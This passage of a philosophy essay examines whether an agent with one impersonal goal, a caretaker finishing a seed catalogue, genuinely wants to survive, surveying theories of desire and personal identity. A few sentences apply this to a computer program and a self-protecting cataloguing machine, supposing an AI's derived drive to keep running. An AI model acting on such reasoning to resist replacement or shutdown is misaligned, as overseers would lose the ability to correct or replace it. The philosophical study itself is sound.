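A defender of Lewis's theory could reply that these preferences make no difference to decisions, since anyone making a decision already exists. Nolan accepts that the simpler theory is adequate for some purposes, but he suspects that the two kinds of desire lead to different choices. His example is an offer of a life without any contact with poor people. He guesses that someone who wants to be in a world without poverty is more likely to accept the offer than someone who wants there to be no poverty.

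The argument about survival depends little on how this dispute is resolved, because dying this afternoon is different from never having existed. Lewis's version of the caretaker's goal refers to her, but it doesn't include a wish that she go on living. If the ceiling kills her and a stranger finishes the catalogue, she has still been part of a world with a complete catalogue, so her goal is achieved even on Lewis's version.

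### Three things the caretaker might want

According to line 6, the caretaker wants to go on existing herself. She might instead, or also, want this particular woman to survive, or want the cataloguer to keep going, whoever fills that role at the time. The table shows which of these wants would be satisfied in three situations.

| What happens | "I survive" | "This woman survives" | "Whoever is cataloguing keeps going" |
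|---|---|---|---|
| She moves the desk and carries on working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She dies, and a colleague who has learned the handwriting takes over | No | No | Yes |
| She lives but goes blind, and nobody takes over | Yes | Yes | No |

The "I" column matches the "this woman" column because the caretaker *is* this woman. The difference between these wants appears when two people have them. Nolan describes two patients with amnesia, D and E, who know that one of them is D and that D is about to have hours of painful surgery. Each wants not to be D, so in one sense they want the same thing, but only E gets it. Similarly, if the caretakers of two seed stores each think "let me survive", we can expect each to move her own desk. If they both want the caretaker in Leeds to survive, one moves her desk and the other telephones Leeds.

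A thought with "I" in it may not be about the person who has it. *Self to Self* discusses someone who expects to wake up after an operation. This expectation might only be a picture of the recovery room through the eyes of the patient who wakes. If the caretaker's "I'll be here tomorrow" were only a picture of tomorrow's drawer through the eyes of whoever opens it, a stranger could make it true. But line 3 is about the person who can read the handwriting now, and its "I" has to refer to that same person in the future to support line 6.

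"This system" is less clear than "this woman" when the system is a computer program, because it could mean the copy running now or any copy of the same program. Which of these to protect depends on the program's beliefs about what will achieve its goal, since the goal itself doesn't specify one.

The caretaker's premises support all three wants, but they support the want for somebody competent most securely. Lines 1, 2 and 5 are enough for her to want *somebody* competent to keep cataloguing, whatever she believes about herself. Adding line 3 gives the desire that she herself survive. If she also knows her own name or post number, she can reach the desire that the person with that name or number survive. When a colleague learns to read the old packets, line 3 becomes false, and the caretaker loses most of her reason to want to survive but keeps all of her reason to want somebody at the desk.

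She really does want herself to survive, even if she wants it only so that somebody will be at the desk. Similarly, a man who exercises for his health, and wants health for his work, still wants to exercise. Her desire for her own survival is a further link in the same kind of chain, and it is the link relevant to the crack above her own desk.

### Acting without "I"

Perhaps the caretaker could protect herself without any first-person thought. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that actions do not need such thoughts. In their example, François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he believes *he himself* is about to be shot and wants not to be. They think it can be enough to explain his ducking that François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François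 will not be shot if François ducks.

Cappelen and Dever offer the action inventory model to show how action could be explained without "I". In this model, an agent has many third-person intentions and a limited range of actions it can perform, and it acts only when an intention matches an action in that range. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that people work this way. They only need it to be possible, because their opponents say that explanations without "I" are *necessarily* incomplete. They also imagine a god who causes all movement and sends François under the table as soon as François believes that François is in danger. The god could also require François to believe "I am François", but doesn't have to.

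In one reply, Anais has the same relevant beliefs and desires about François as he does, but she runs for help while he ducks. Cappelen and Dever can explain the difference by saying that "François ducks" is an action available to François and not to her. Stephan Torre answers that availability isn't enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*. Anais might, without knowing it, have a magical power to make François duck, and she presumably wouldn't use it. On Torre's view, François also needs to believe that ducking is one of *his own* available actions.

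Torre seems to be right about agents who have to work out what they can do, but the reply doesn't show that *every* possible agent needs first-person beliefs. Cappelen and Dever also describe a demigod, Semiramis, who intends things without keeping track of which intentions will succeed. Some of them simply come true, so such a being doesn't need to know what it can do.

Unlike Semiramis, the caretaker who reads the staffing report could move the desk of the holder of post 14 all along, but she does so only once she thinks of the holder as "I". An engineer could, however, build a cataloguing machine, unit 7, in which the thought "unit 7 must keep running" directly triggers its motors. If this machine had a derived desire, it would be for unit 7 to survive. It would protect itself as reliably as the caretaker does, but line 6 would still be false of it, because it would have no desire that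 it would express with "I".

### Would a replacement do?

In "The Importance of Being Identical", Perry argues that much of our special reason to want to survive comes from our projects. Someone halfway through writing a book has a reason to want there to be a person next year who will finish it, and normally that person will be her. But if this is why she wants to survive, a replacement who would continue the book just as well could serve her purpose too.

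This is close to the caretaker's situation, except that Perry is talking about ordinary people with many projects. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, says that he and Perry agree on the main point, that "the importance of identity is derivative". Perry thinks a replica with all of someone's memories and character would not be the original person, while Parfit thinks we could say that it was. But both think that being replicated in this way is as good as surviving.

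Parfit supports his claim with a case of division, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Importance of Being Identical* (2005) sets out. A person can survive losing half of her brain. If she could also survive getting a new body, she could survive as one half of her brain in a new body. Suppose surgeons put the two halves into two different bodies, and call the resulting people Lefty and Righty. She can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. So it seems that she is neither and has not survived. But if she had bribed a nurse to drop the right half, she would have survived as Lefty. It is hard to see what she would have gained from the bribe. If she would have gained nothing, identity isn't what she has reason to care about.

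Parfit holds that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. Lefty and Righty are both linked to the original person in these ways.

The caretaker's goal doesn't require this either. A stranger who had learned the old handwriting would serve it well without sharing any of her memories. A replica of her with ruined eyesight would have nearly everything that Parfit thinks matters in survival, but would be useless to the catalogue. The MIT notes compare survival to having biological eyes, which are valuable only because we see with them, so replacing them with good enough artificial eyes would be no loss. This fits the caretaker's view of herself rather well, since she needs next year's cataloguer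 to be skilled and willing to do the work.

One consequence of Parfit's view does apply to the caretaker. Connectedness comes in degrees, and he thinks it can't be irrational to care less about one's distant future on the grounds that fewer of one's present hopes and plans will last until then. If the caretaker expects to lose interest in seeds by sixty, her survival after that would do little to serve her present goal.

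An agent might also prefer itself to an equally skilled replacement because it has direct control over its own actions. *The practical importance of personal identity* traces our special concern for ourselves to this control, since normally we are the only people whose actions we control just by making decisions. The caretaker can decide to check every packet twice tomorrow, but she would have to persuade a colleague to do it. However, the paper also argues from cases of amnesia and replication that direct control and identity need not go together. A replica that acted on the caretaker's decisions would be as dependable as she is.

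Perry's argument doesn't extend, though, to projects that essentially involve the person who has them. Someone who wants to climb a mountain before she dies will not be satisfied if a replica climbs it. Similarly, if the caretaker wanted to be *the one who finishes* the catalogue, no replacement would do. But then her goal would not be impersonal, because the "I" would already be in line 1.

Bělohrad's *Self-Concern Without Anticipation* (2016) gives a reason to think that much ordinary self-concern involves oneself in this way. He imagines patients who learn before surgery that the doctor plans to abuse them under general anaesthetic without leaving a trace. They would be horrified, although they would never experience the abuse. Bělohrad concludes that self-concern comes from wanting to live a meaningful life, not from wanting good experiences. A replacement could finish someone's book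 but couldn't live her life for her. If Bělohrad is right, projects that a replacement could take over explain only part of why people want to survive.

Other philosophers think that some concern for one's own survival isn't derived from anything else. Hummel (2018) discusses two of them in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*. Mark Johnston treats concern for one's own future as a basic pattern of concern, like concern for friends and family, which is reasonable unless informed criticism undermines it. Susan Wolf thinks it doesn't need justifying, because we can't help having it. Most people do seem to have this basic concern, which fits Hume's "love of life". That limits what Perry's argument can show about us, but not what the derivation shows about the caretaker, who has no such concern.

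Wolf also claims that it is conceptually as well as biologically impossible not to care about one's own future, because forming intentions and making rational decisions inevitably involve this concern. If she is right, the caretaker could not exist. The biological claim may well be true of humans, but the conceptual one is harder to accept. To form an intention for tomorrow, the caretaker has to expect that she will probably be there, but she doesn't have to value being there for its own sake. Nolan's character Sadsack is a more extreme case. He wants above all never to have existed, and since he does exist, he might prefer to stop existing quickly. Nolan allows that this may be irrational, but points out that we could still use Sadsack's preferences to predict what he would do.

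## What makes a state of mind a desire

If the caretaker wants to survive, she wants it for the sake of the catalogue. Whether she really wants it depends on what wanting is, and philosophers have at least five theories. Each treats something that usually accompanies wanting as the essential part. Someone who wants tea, for example, tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, thinks it a good idea and keeps thinking about it. In most people these things occur together, so it rarely matters which is essential. It matters for the caretaker because she cares about her life only as a means, and some of them may be missing.

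Lauria and Deonna (2017) report in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* that many philosophers since Plato have thought that nobody can desire what they already have. On any theory of desire, this principle would rule out the caretaker's desire if it were only to be alive now. But her being alive next month is what would help the catalogue, and she doesn't have that yet.

### Being disposed to act

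According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that desires are dispositions to act. In its simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This version counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to. Similarly, coughing when she breathes in dust helps keep the caretaker alive, but it isn't evidence that she wants to live.

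Michael Smith adds belief to the account, so that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The woman's stutter doesn't come from a belief that it will achieve anything, so she no longer counts as wanting to stutter.

On one account, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player shows that this may not be enough. The player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is therefore disposed to do something he believes will produce a double fault, though he doesn't want one. One reply is that he isn't disposed to do *whatever* he believes will produce a double fault, since he isn't ready to hit the ball over the fence. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau instead hold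 that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce actions, and it is not the function of a belief about double faults to cause them.

Warren Quinn's example is harder to deal with. He imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, adds that this "Radio Man" goes out of his way to press buttons when he believes this will turn a radio on. Radio Man therefore seems to meet Smith's definition. But Quinn could not see how such a state would give him any reason to turn on a radio, even one within easy reach.

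Smithies concludes that Radio Man has no desire to turn on radios, on the premise that final desires always give us some reason to act. Other philosophers dispute that premise. Graham Oddie and Daniel Friedrich agree that he has no such desire, but according to Lauria and Deonna, their reason is that he sees nothing good in what he is doing. A defender of the action-based theory can reply that Radio Man does want to turn on radios and that the desire is merely pointless. But if anything that gets us to act counts as a desire, according to lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare, then it is trivially true that we have a desire whenever we act. Saying that someone moved a desk because she wanted to survive would then explain very little.

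Unlike Radio Man, the caretaker can explain her action. She moved the desk because otherwise the catalogue won't get finished. But if we ask why she wants it finished, she has no more to say than he does. So if his problem is that he can't say what the point is, the same problem affects her final desire, that the catalogue be finished, but not her desire to live. She also gets some satisfaction when the catalogue is finished, whoever finishes it, while he gets nothing out of the radios.

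On Smith's definition, the caretaker probably does want to survive. Moving her desk is poor evidence on its own, since she might have been protecting the packets. We would learn more from whether she would also wear a hard hat or see a doctor if she believed that would keep her alive, and whether she would stop if she lost that belief. The definition also makes derived desires easy to acquire. Someone who is disposed to do whatever she thinks will get the catalogue finished, and who thinks she must be alive for this, is already disposed to keep herself alive, as long as she puts the two together. The definition doesn't require feelings, so an agent without them could want to survive in the same way.

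The theory may also be too strict. People seem able to want things that no action could bring about. Nolan's Sadsack, for example, wants never to have been born. Action theorists can reply that these are only wishes, or that people do have a disposition to act but sensible people don't act on it.

### Taking pleasure in the prospect

On pleasure-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson supports the theory with the Weather Watchers, imaginary intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and care a great deal about the local weather. It is natural to say that they want sunshine, even though they cannot act at all.

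Carolyn Morillo uses neuroscience to argue for a pleasure-based theory of desire. She identifies episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Because these releases also combine with beliefs to cause action, she concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure. Taken strictly, her theory implies that the caretaker wants to survive only during such an episode, and not while she is absorbed in drawer nine. Critics of pleasure-based theories object that pleasure is normally an effect of getting what one wants, or of seeming to get it, and so cannot be the desire itself.

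Smithies defends a revised version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in *imagining* it. He gives the example of Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again. The idea appeals to her only because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance, and she would lose interest if she became sure either way. Believing that she will watch it never pleases her, but imagining it does. Survival may be a little like this for many people, who take no pleasure in being alive until something makes them doubt that they will stay alive.

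Derived desires are a problem for all these versions. Fred Feldman imagines Bob, who wants beer but has a broken car and faces a long walk to the shop in the hot sun. Bob seems to want to take the walk, but the idea of it gives him no pleasure. Smithies replies that Bob may take pleasure in the walk *as a means*, so that he is annoyed when a parade blocks the road and pleased when he finds a way round it. In that case, he wants to walk. If he has no such feelings, Smithies accepts that he doesn't want to walk and does so because he wants beer and believes that this is the only way to get it.

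The same applies to the caretaker. Suppose a builder inspects the crack and says that the ceiling will hold. If she is relieved, for the catalogue's sake, that she will live, she wants to survive. If she feels nothing, she had no desire to live when she moved the desk, and she moved it because she wanted the catalogue finished and believed she was needed to finish it.

On this theory, an agent without feelings has no desires at all, including the desire for a finished catalogue. The four-step argument would then fail at its first step, since the agent would have no desire from which a desire to survive could derive.

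### Seeing something as good, or dwelling on it

Socrates may have thought that wanting something is just believing that it is good. David Lewis raised a technical difficulty by showing that equating how strongly a rational person is motivated towards something with how strongly she believes it is good leads to inconsistency within a familiar form of decision theory. Stampe and Oddie avoid this difficulty because they hold that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, where this appearance is more like a perception than a judgment. Stampe points out that people can consistently call something good while saying it doesn't seem good to them, but they can't consistently say they want something that doesn't seem good to them.

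The caretaker believes that her survival is useful. If it also looks good to her, as a ladder looks good to someone stuck on a roof, then she wants to survive, because the definition isn't limited to things that look good in themselves. But if she has only worked out on paper that her survival adds 70 percentage points to the catalogue's chances, and it doesn't strike her as good at all, then she has a belief that her survival is useful, but no desire to survive.

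It is less clear whether things can appear good to an agent without feelings. Friedrich thinks desiring involves a feeling of need, which would exclude such an agent. If seeing something as good is more like recognising a face, perhaps feelings are unnecessary. A related puzzle is that rats seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that they represent anything as good.

In T. M. Scanlon's "directed-attention" sense, a person desires something if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. Scanlon offers this as a sufficient condition for desire, not a complete theory. It best fits active desires, but one can extend it to dormant ones by requiring only a disposition to attend in this way.

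When the caretaker notices the crack, she attends to the crack itself, the noise of the plaster and whether there is room for the desk by the window. These bear on *whether* she will survive, while Scanlon's definition is about reasons *for* surviving. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar worry about football fans, whose desire for a win draws their attention to any news of the game, not just to reasons for wanting the win. On a strict reading, then, the caretaker wants to survive only if her thoughts keep returning to the unfinished drawers as a reason to stay alive. An agent without feelings could perhaps do this, if seeing something in a favourable light doesn't require them.

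### Learning from reward

The last theory comes from Fred Dretske and Timothy Schroeder (not the Mark Schroeder who argued with Raz). Dretske held that our desires determine what drives reward-based learning. Schroeder went further and held that to desire something just is to use representations of it to drive such learning.

"Reward" is a technical term here. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains that the reward system keeps computing two quantities, the reward it expects and the reward it receives, and compares them:

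learning signal = reward received − reward expected

Suppose the caretaker tries a new way of sorting packets. If her reward system expected 2 units of reward and a quickly finished drawer brings 5, the signal is +3 and she becomes more likely to sort that way again. If the drawer brings only 1, the signal is −1 and she becomes less likely to do so. On Schroeder's theory, she counts as wanting finished drawers because her brain treats them as rewards.

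Schroeder developed the theory further with Nomy Arpaly. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that neither motivation nor feeling is essential to desire in their joint book, so an agent that has no feelings, or one that can't move, can still have desires. On this account, Radio Man is disposed to turn on radios but doesn't want to, because a disposition to act isn't enough for desire. Pober wonders, though, about a Radio Man whose reward system does respond when a radio comes on.

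Arpaly and Schroeder designed the theory for final desires. They say that derived desires lack "interesting lives of their own" and merely manifest a person's final desires together with her beliefs. On this approach, the caretaker wants to survive only in the sense that she wants the catalogue and believes she is needed for it. Whether her desire to live is derived depends on what her brain treats as a reward. It is derived if only finished drawers are rewarding. If narrow escapes from falling plaster were rewarding in their own right, she would have a final desire to live and would no longer fit the example.

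Even some people who like the theory's general approach have criticized it. Pober describes Marge, who finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along, since her brain was already set up to find them rewarding. Pober therefore identifies desires with the reward that the system *expects*. A reviewer of Schroeder's earlier book, also in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, questions the step from reward to desire. In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person wants and has perhaps earned, but in learning theory it is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. A discovery about reward in the learning-theory sense may therefore have no bearing on reward in the ordinary sense.

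Some philosophers hold "holistic" theories, on which someone has a desire if she has enough of these features, though how many are enough is somewhat vague. The caretaker acts to stay alive and pays attention to threats. She has most of the usual features if she is also relieved when the builder says the ceiling is safe, and is a borderline case if she isn't.

| Theory | Does the caretaker want to survive? | What would settle it | Can an agent without feelings have desires? |
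|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based | Probably | Whether she would do other things she believed would keep her alive | Yes |
| Pleasure-based | Only if the prospect pleases her | How she feels when the builder passes the ceiling | No |
| Good-based | Yes, if survival looks good to her as a means | Whether it strikes her as good or she has only calculated that it is useful | Unclear |
| Attention-based | Only if she dwells on reasons to stay alive | Where her thoughts keep returning | Perhaps |
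| Learning-based | Only as a product of her final desire and her belief | What her brain treats as a reward | Yes |

### Two senses of "want"

Some of this disagreement may be about what "want" means. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) argues that the word has two senses. In the *behavioural* sense, we want whatever we are disposed to try to get, and we want to do anything we do voluntarily. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, we want only what appeals to us, what we are at least a little enthusiastic about and tend to view with pleasure.

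Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling. A man is longing for a walk in the country when he gets a note from a depressed acquaintance, and with a sinking heart he visits the acquaintance instead. He can truthfully say that he didn't want to visit at all. But nobody forced him, so it also seems true that he wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk. Both statements can be true if "want" has a different sense in each.

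Heathwood is mainly interested in the theory that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. The behavioural sense of "desire" causes trouble for this theory, which he illustrates with a man who gives up cigarettes because he knows they cause cancer. For a month the man has intense cravings, but at every moment he most wants not to smoke, and he doesn't. The month is miserable even though he gets what he most wants throughout. In another version, he dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, so he never benefits from quitting. Heathwood's explanation is that the man is attracted to smoking but not to abstaining.

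A person can be genuinely attracted to something he wants only as a means. Heathwood gives the example of a father who very much wants to see A's on his son's school report. If the son earns straight A's, this seems good for the father, although he may want the A's only as a means to something else, and might have to think for a while to work out what. Heathwood was once tempted by a simpler explanation of the smoker's case: the smoker wanted to abstain only as a means to staying healthy, and only final desires count towards a person's good. He now doubts this because of cases like the father's.

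A person can also have a final desire without a genuine attraction. Someone craving the last slice of pizza lets a friend have it because that is the selfless thing to do. He may want to be selfless for its own sake and still find nothing appealing in watching his friend eat. Heathwood thinks final desires and genuine attractions often coincide, but that attraction is what matters when they don't.

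The school report is a less convincing example than the smoker. Suppose the school had printed the A's by mistake and the son had failed everything. The father would see the A's he wanted to see, but probably nothing good would have happened to him apart from some brief pleasure. This suggests that his son's success was what benefited him in the original case. Heathwood offers the example only to hint at his worry, and it does at least show that people can get excited about a means.

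The caretaker's desire to live could therefore be of either kind and still be derived. She might wait for the builder's verdict as eagerly as the father waits for the report, or put on a hard hat as joylessly as the smoker leaves his cigarettes in the drawer.

### Whether death would be bad for her

Suppose that it is good for people to get what they want. If the ceiling kills the caretaker and the catalogue stays unfinished, two of her desires, with strengths of 10 and 7, go unsatisfied. It would be odd to say that she has lost 17, because she wanted to live only for the sake of the catalogue, and adding the two counts one misfortune twice. Smithies similarly thinks that derived desires provide no reasons for action of their own, because counting such reasons separately would be double counting.

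The usual remedy is to count only final desires. Her death is then bad for her if it stops the catalogue from being finished, but her desire to live doesn't make it worse. On Heathwood's theory, her frustrated desire to live counts if living genuinely appealed to her. It also counts on a theory that says satisfying *any* behavioural desire is good for a person. Heathwood reports that economists and decision theorists tend to use the behavioural sense of "desire", partly because choices are easier to measure than attraction.

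Death can also be bad for people because of what they would have wanted later. In one of Heathwood's examples, a man diverts a runaway trolley from five workers onto himself. He brings about the outcome he most prefers, but he loses the satisfactions he would have had if he had lived. This loss is probably a large part of what makes death bad for most of us. It matters much less for the caretaker, who has only one final desire and, unless she finds new interests, nothing more to gain once the last card is written.

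Heathwood imagines an agent without feelings, a perfectly calm being that plays chess and tries to win but isn't at all pleased when it wins and doesn't mind when it loses. He compares it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, rather than to Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. Heathwood thinks that winning does such a being no good. He also thinks that nothing else does, but notes that his argument doesn't need this second claim, since achievement or knowledge might be good for the being on other theories of welfare. Smithies denies welfare both to "zombies", which behave as we do without being conscious, and to "Vulcans", which are conscious but never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant.

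If a caretaker without feelings died, an action-based theorist could say that her desire to live had been frustrated. Deciding what desires are does not settle whether this was bad *for her*, and Heathwood and Smithies would both say that it wasn't. Heathwood says he would keep his theory of welfare even if Schroeder were right about desire, but would call himself a "genuine attraction theorist" instead of a desire theorist.

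### What "genuine" can mean

Someone who asks whether the caretaker has a *genuine* desire to survive could be asking any of these questions:

- Does she have a desire directed at her own survival, which guides what she does in the light of her beliefs?
- Is that desire something over and above her desire for the catalogue and her belief that she is needed?
- Does surviving appeal to her?
- Is it good for her, in itself, that the desire is satisfied?

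On the *constitutive view*, the agent's desire to survive consists only of her final desire and her means-end belief, suitably related. Cox names Michael Smith as the most prominent defender of the idea that the final desire and the belief at least partly make up the derived desire. On the *separate-state view*, her desire to survive is a further state that the final desire and the belief cause. Both views therefore answer yes to the question about guidance.

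Defenders of the *tendency view* deny that she has any desire with this content. They say she is only disposed to choose what keeps her in existence. On the simplest action-based theory, such a disposition is already a desire, so they need a more demanding theory. On the *planning view*, an intention or plan, rather than a desire, directs her to the means.

None of these views settles whether surviving appeals to her or is good for her. A defender of the separate-state view can think that she has the further desire but feels no enthusiasm for it, and a defender of the constitutive view can allow that she is delighted when the builder approves the ceiling.

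## The view that a derived desire is only the goal and the belief together

On the constitutive view, once the caretaker has put together her wish for a finished catalogue and her belief that she has to be alive for it, she wants to survive, and nothing further has to happen in her mind. Michael Smith gave the best-known statement of this view in his 2004 exchange with Harcourt. Cox quotes him as saying that derived desires are "nothing over and above" the final desires and means-end beliefs that explain them. More exactly, Smith identifies a derived desire with having the final desire and the belief "standing in a suitable relation".

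Smith accepts that the caretaker wants to live. Suppose a company's cheques need the signatures of two directors. When both have signed a cheque, the company has authorised the payment. The authorisation is real, and the bank will act on it, but it isn't a third signature. On Smith's view, the caretaker's desire to survive is like the authorisation. On the separate-state view, it is more like a letter that a secretary sends to the bank once both directors have signed. The signatures led to the letter, but it is a separate document and could still be on the banker's desk after the directors had changed their minds.

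Some philosophers go further than Smith and count only final desires as desires. A comment on the blog post *theorizing about desire* (2008) gives an example that seems to support them. A prisoner wants to escape so that he can be with his wife and children. If he got out and never saw them, he wouldn't say "at least I escaped from prison!", so perhaps he only ever wanted to see his family. But Smith can say that the prisoner did want to escape, and that this desire consisted in wanting to see his family and believing that escape would make this possible, which is why escape alone is no consolation. A separate-state theorist can also explain the lack of consolation, since on that view the prisoner still wanted to escape only as a means. The example therefore doesn't help us choose between Smith's view and the separate-state view.

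### The argument from necessitation

One argument for Smith's view starts from the thought that a fully rational agent can't want an end, believe that something promotes it, and fail to want that thing. Cox calls this the argument from necessitation. His own example is Jane, who wants to exercise because she wants to keep her health. In the caretaker's case, the argument is:

1. Necessarily, if she wants the catalogue finished, believes that her survival promotes this, and is fully rational, then she wants to survive.
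2. The best explanation of this necessary connection is that her wanting to survive consists wholly in her having the goal, having the belief and being fully rational.
3. So her wanting to survive consists wholly in these things.

Premise 1 is plausible, since a caretaker without a desire to survive would seem irrational. Premise 2 depends on ruling out two other explanations. The first is that having the goal, having the belief and being rational consist partly in wanting to survive. The second is that some deeper fact underlies all three and the desire itself. Cox sees no candidate for this deeper fact. The first explanation initially looks odd, since neither the goal nor the belief seems to contain a desire to survive.

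Cox thinks the argument fails, however, because "fully rational" can mean two things. It can mean that the caretaker actually complies with every requirement of rationality, or that she is disposed to comply and nothing is stopping her.

If being fully rational means complying with the requirements of rationality, premise 1 is true, because one of those requirements is to want the means to one's ends. But then wanting to survive is part of what makes her fully rational, so being fully rational can't be part of what makes up her wanting to survive. Cox compares this to a law that requires people to pay their taxes by the end of the financial year. Necessarily, anyone who has fully complied by then has paid. The payment is part of the compliance, and nobody would conclude that the compliance is part of the payment. So the reversed explanation is right, and premise 2 is false. A separate-state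 theorist can accept premise 1 on this reading, because if the desire to survive is a further state, a caretaker without it has not fully complied.

If "fully rational" means she is disposed to comply, premise 1 is false. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who used a parallel argument about self-knowledge, compared a person's rationality to the dryness of the powder in a bomb. Dry powder explodes when someone lights it, but the explosion doesn't consist in the spark and the dry powder, and it follows from them only because of the laws of nature. Cox thinks the link between a disposition, its trigger and its effect is never stronger than this, even when nothing interferes, so there is no strict necessity for premise 2 to explain.

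We could add to premise 1 that the caretaker's disposition operates. That restores the necessity, but it also brings back the problem with the taxes, because her coming to want to survive is part of that operation.

Shoemaker concluded that, for someone with enough rationality, intelligence and grasp of concepts, believing that you believe it is about to rain is nothing more than believing that it is about to rain. Amy Kind made essentially this objection to his view in 2003. Philosophers of introspection have largely accepted it, and most of them reject Shoemaker's conclusion. According to Cox, most philosophers who write about desire have not noticed that the objection also applies to the constitutive view of derived desires, which remains widely accepted.

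### The argument from cognitive dynamics

Cox thinks a better argument for Smith's view starts from how a rational person's derived desires appear and disappear with the ends and beliefs behind them. Cox asks what kind of mind would work like this.

Cox assumes that a mental state is a particular belief or desire because of the role it plays. The caretaker's desire to survive is therefore whatever plays the role of such a desire, which includes getting her to move the desk when she thinks the ceiling might fall. On the causal hypothesis, her goal and her belief produce a further state that plays this role, while on the constitutive hypothesis, the goal and the belief together play it. Cox thinks the choice between the hypotheses is an empirical question, which a much more advanced cognitive science could in principle settle by finding out which states play which roles. In the meantime, he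 offers three considerations in favour of the constitutive hypothesis.

A mind needs fewer states if derived desires are not separate states. Suppose the caretaker knows of ten things that would help finish the catalogue. On the constitutive view, she needs one desire and ten beliefs to want all of them, which makes 11 states. On the separate-state view, she needs ten further desires, each of which depends on the original desire and one of the beliefs. That makes 21 states, with 20 connections between them.

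Cox thinks economy is the weakest of his three considerations, and it may not even favour the constitutive view. The caretaker wants a hard hat because it would keep her alive, and she wants to be alive because of the catalogue. If her mind stores the desire to live as a state of its own, she can start from there when she sees a hat in the cupboard. If it doesn't, she has to connect the hat with the catalogue again each time. Storing the desire takes up room and working it out again takes effort, and it isn't obvious which uses more of a brain's resources.

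Cox gives more weight to the worry that a separate desire would have nothing to do. If the caretaker is rational and has the goal and the belief, she is already disposed to act as though she wanted to live. A further state with the same effects would be redundant. (David Chan uses redundancy to support a more radical conclusion, that there are no derived desires at all.)

This would be a good objection to a desire that sat alongside the goal and the belief and pushed in the same direction. But a separate-state theorist can put the desire *between* them and the action. Flipping a switch is enough to turn on a light if the wiring works, and this doesn't make the wiring redundant. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, describes three ways in which wanting a soda might get someone to put coins in a vending machine:

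- The desire for the soda and the belief about the machine produce the action directly.
- They produce a desire to put the coins in, and that desire produces the action.
- The person also has a standing desire to take the means to her ends, whatever they are.

If the desire to put the coins in produces the action, it is not redundant, because without it the coins would stay in her pocket. Finlay leaves the details of the mechanism to cognitive scientists. The redundancy argument assumes that the goal and the belief can produce the action without such a desire, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

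### Why derived desires disappear

Cox gives most weight to a consideration that Smith also used. Smith finds it striking that a derived desire disappears immediately when the agent loses the end or the belief, because he sees no reason why it should if they had merely caused it. Effects often outlast their causes, as a burn remains after the stove has cooled. But if the desire consists in the end and the belief, it disappears when either of them does, just as a cheque is no longer valid if one of the directors crosses out her signature.

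Cox thinks this doesn't follow, because some effects last only as long as their causes do. A light stays on only while its switch is on, but the light and the switch are distinct. A separate desire to survive could depend on the caretaker's goal and belief in the same way.

He still thinks the constitutive view has the better explanation. A separate-state theorist must also assume that a derived desire continues to depend on the states that caused it. We would expect this kind of dependence to fail sometimes, as switches do, leaving a *stray desire*, which is a want for a means that persists after the agent has lost the end or the belief linking the means to it. Cox says that any stray desires remain unobserved, which is what we should expect if Smith is right.

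How much this supports Smith depends partly on how hard anyone has looked. Experiments on animals and people bear on the question directly. But Cox's starting observation is about fully rational people, and separate-state theorists also expect such people to give up their derived desires on time. The two views differ about people who are less than fully rational.

If the caretaker's desire to live consists in her goal and her belief, it ends as soon as either does, however tired or muddled she is. Being muddled could stop her from acquiring the desire, because she might fail to put the goal and the belief together, but it could never make her slow to lose it. This is a surprisingly strong claim, because in ordinary life people seem slow both to acquire such desires and to lose them.

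Suppose a colleague tells the caretaker over lunch that he has learned to read the old handwriting and could finish the catalogue as well as she could. She believes him and thinks no more about it. That afternoon the ceiling creaks, and she reaches for her hard hat. A separate-state theorist can say that her desire to live hasn't yet changed to match her new belief. On Smith's view, she can't be acting on that desire, because she no longer has it. She must have reached for the hat for some other reason, which might be habit, a plan she made that morning, or the old belief, if she hadn't quite given it up.

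Explanations like these will often be plausible, which makes the constitutive view hard to refute. They also make the lack of reported stray desires weaker evidence for the view, because anyone who already accepts it will describe an apparent stray desire as something else.

### Whether two states can be a third

Even if the goal and the belief together have all the effects of a desire to survive, they may not together be such a desire. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, but there is no third, stronger person who carries it. The constitutive hypothesis includes the claim that the goal and the belief make up a state that has these effects. Someone could accept that the goal and the belief jointly have the effects but reject the claim that they make up such a state.

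On the simplest action-based theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the caretaker wants to survive if she is disposed to keep herself alive, whether one state or two produce that disposition. On a pleasure-based theory, the goal and the belief would also have to make the prospect of living pleasant to her. The redundancy argument is about dispositions to act, so it doesn't show that a separate state would be redundant if a desire requires more than such a disposition.

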